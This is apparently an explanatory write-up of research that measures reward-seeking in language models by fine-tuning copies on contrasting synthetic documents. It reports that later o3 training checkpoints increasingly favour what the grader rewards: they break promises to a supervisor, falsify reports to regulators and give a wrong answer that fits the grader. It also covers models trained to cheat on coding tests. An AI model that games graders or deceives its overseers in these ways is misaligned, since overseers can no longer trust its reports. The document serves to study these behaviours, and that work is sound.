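Højmark and colleagues first tried the method on three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model. They had trained one version to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method identified the intended authority every time. On three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers attribute this to weak training, because the original model already favoured the grader and the training did move it towards users.

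A more independent check used two models that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on programming tests. On one style of code, the average difference between the two copies' rates rose from 33 percentage points in the original gpt-oss-120b to 86 in the version that cheated. For the other model, Kimi K2.5, it rose from 2 to 15. Redwood Research already had the impression that the training had affected gpt-oss-120b more strongly. The synthetic documents never mentioned the cheating methods, so the models seem to have learned a broader tendency to pursue what graders reward.

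#### What happened to o3 during training

The main experiment used four checkpoints (saved versions) from a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3. The run aimed to improve the model's capabilities and included no safety training. The experiment paired four authorities: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and EU law. EU law served as a control because it should matter little to a model writing code. Each checkpoint needed 36 fine-tuned copies to cover the six pairs of authorities, three coding styles and two directions.

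Averaged over 14 sets of tasks, the grader's advantage over each of the other three authorities grew between the first and last checkpoints (estimated probability 1.000 for each). The gaps between the other authorities changed much less, although the gap between users and EU law probably grew too (probability 0.98). The trend varied between tasks. For instance, the grader's advantage over users probably shrank in tasks that combined programming with an ethical dilemma.

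The researchers then replaced coding style with honesty. In one task, the model must promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but it needs that tool to finish the work. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task and that OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, and the other learned the reverse.

| Checkpoint | Promises broken if the grader rewards finishing | Promises broken if the grader rewards honesty | Gap in log-odds |
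|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The late checkpoint had already broken its promise at close to the 87% rate before it saw any documents, so learning that the leadership demanded honesty made little difference. Learning that the grader rewarded honesty, however, almost stopped it from breaking the promise. A second task, in which the model could falsify reports to regulators, showed the same pattern.

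Some of the model's written reasoning supported the same conclusion. In an example from *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), OpenAI's summary of the research, a user asks a late checkpoint for a random odd number. A stray block of data in the prompt indicates that the grader rewards even numbers, and the model answers 4. The researchers picked such examples by hand, so the examples don't show how common the behaviour is.

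#### Other explanations for the trend

Later checkpoints might follow the grader more because they remember the documents better. They mentioned the documents' claims more often in their reasoning, even when the researchers compared reasoning of similar length. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis using only samples in which a model recalled the preferences correctly. The grader's advantage over each authority still grew, with a probability of at least 0.997 in each case. But this restriction left very little data from the early checkpoint, at most 1.1% of its samples on each of ten sets of tasks.

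Alternatively, graders may be more closely associated with code than users or company leaders are, and a model that is better at programming may give such associations more weight. The researchers suggest testing this by setting the grader against Python's official style guide, but have not done so. The honesty results make this explanation less likely, since they concern broken promises and false reports.

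The evidence also comes from a single training run and mostly from short tasks. Fine-tuning may have changed the models in other ways, and the documents needed many revisions before the method worked reliably. If the method found no gap in a new model, that could be because the documents had failed to change its beliefs.

A positive result doesn't show why the model seeks the grader's approval. The model might value approval for its own sake or as a way to protect some other goal. Redwood Research argues that motivations close to reward-seeking carry different risks, so a tester would need further experiments to tell them apart.

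### How far the results apply to pure predictors

The o3 results fit what van der Weij and colleagues predicted about reward-seeking, but the results don't show that learning to predict also encourages it. If prediction training had produced the whole tendency, it shouldn't have grown so much during reinforcement learning. Some of the small gap at the early checkpoint could have come from prediction training, but that checkpoint had also gone through some reinforcement learning, and the experiment didn't include the base model.

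None of these experiments tested whether a base model makes its own text easier to predict, which is porby's leading candidate. Højmark and colleagues note that their method could measure other tendencies, and a tester might adapt it to measure this one. The documents could describe, without giving examples, two fictional kinds of report, one that follows a fixed template and one that varies freely. A second copy of the model would learn the same facts with the two kinds swapped.

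The tester would then give both copies openings that could lead to either kind of report. If the documents mentioned both kinds equally often, a faithful predictor's probability for each kind should be the same in both copies. A model that favoured easy predictions would give more probability to whichever kind it had learned was written to the template. The tester would still need to rule out another explanation, since a model might give that kind more probability because it associates fixed templates with common reports. One way to control for this would be to state in the documents how common each kind is, and check that both copies had learned those frequencies.
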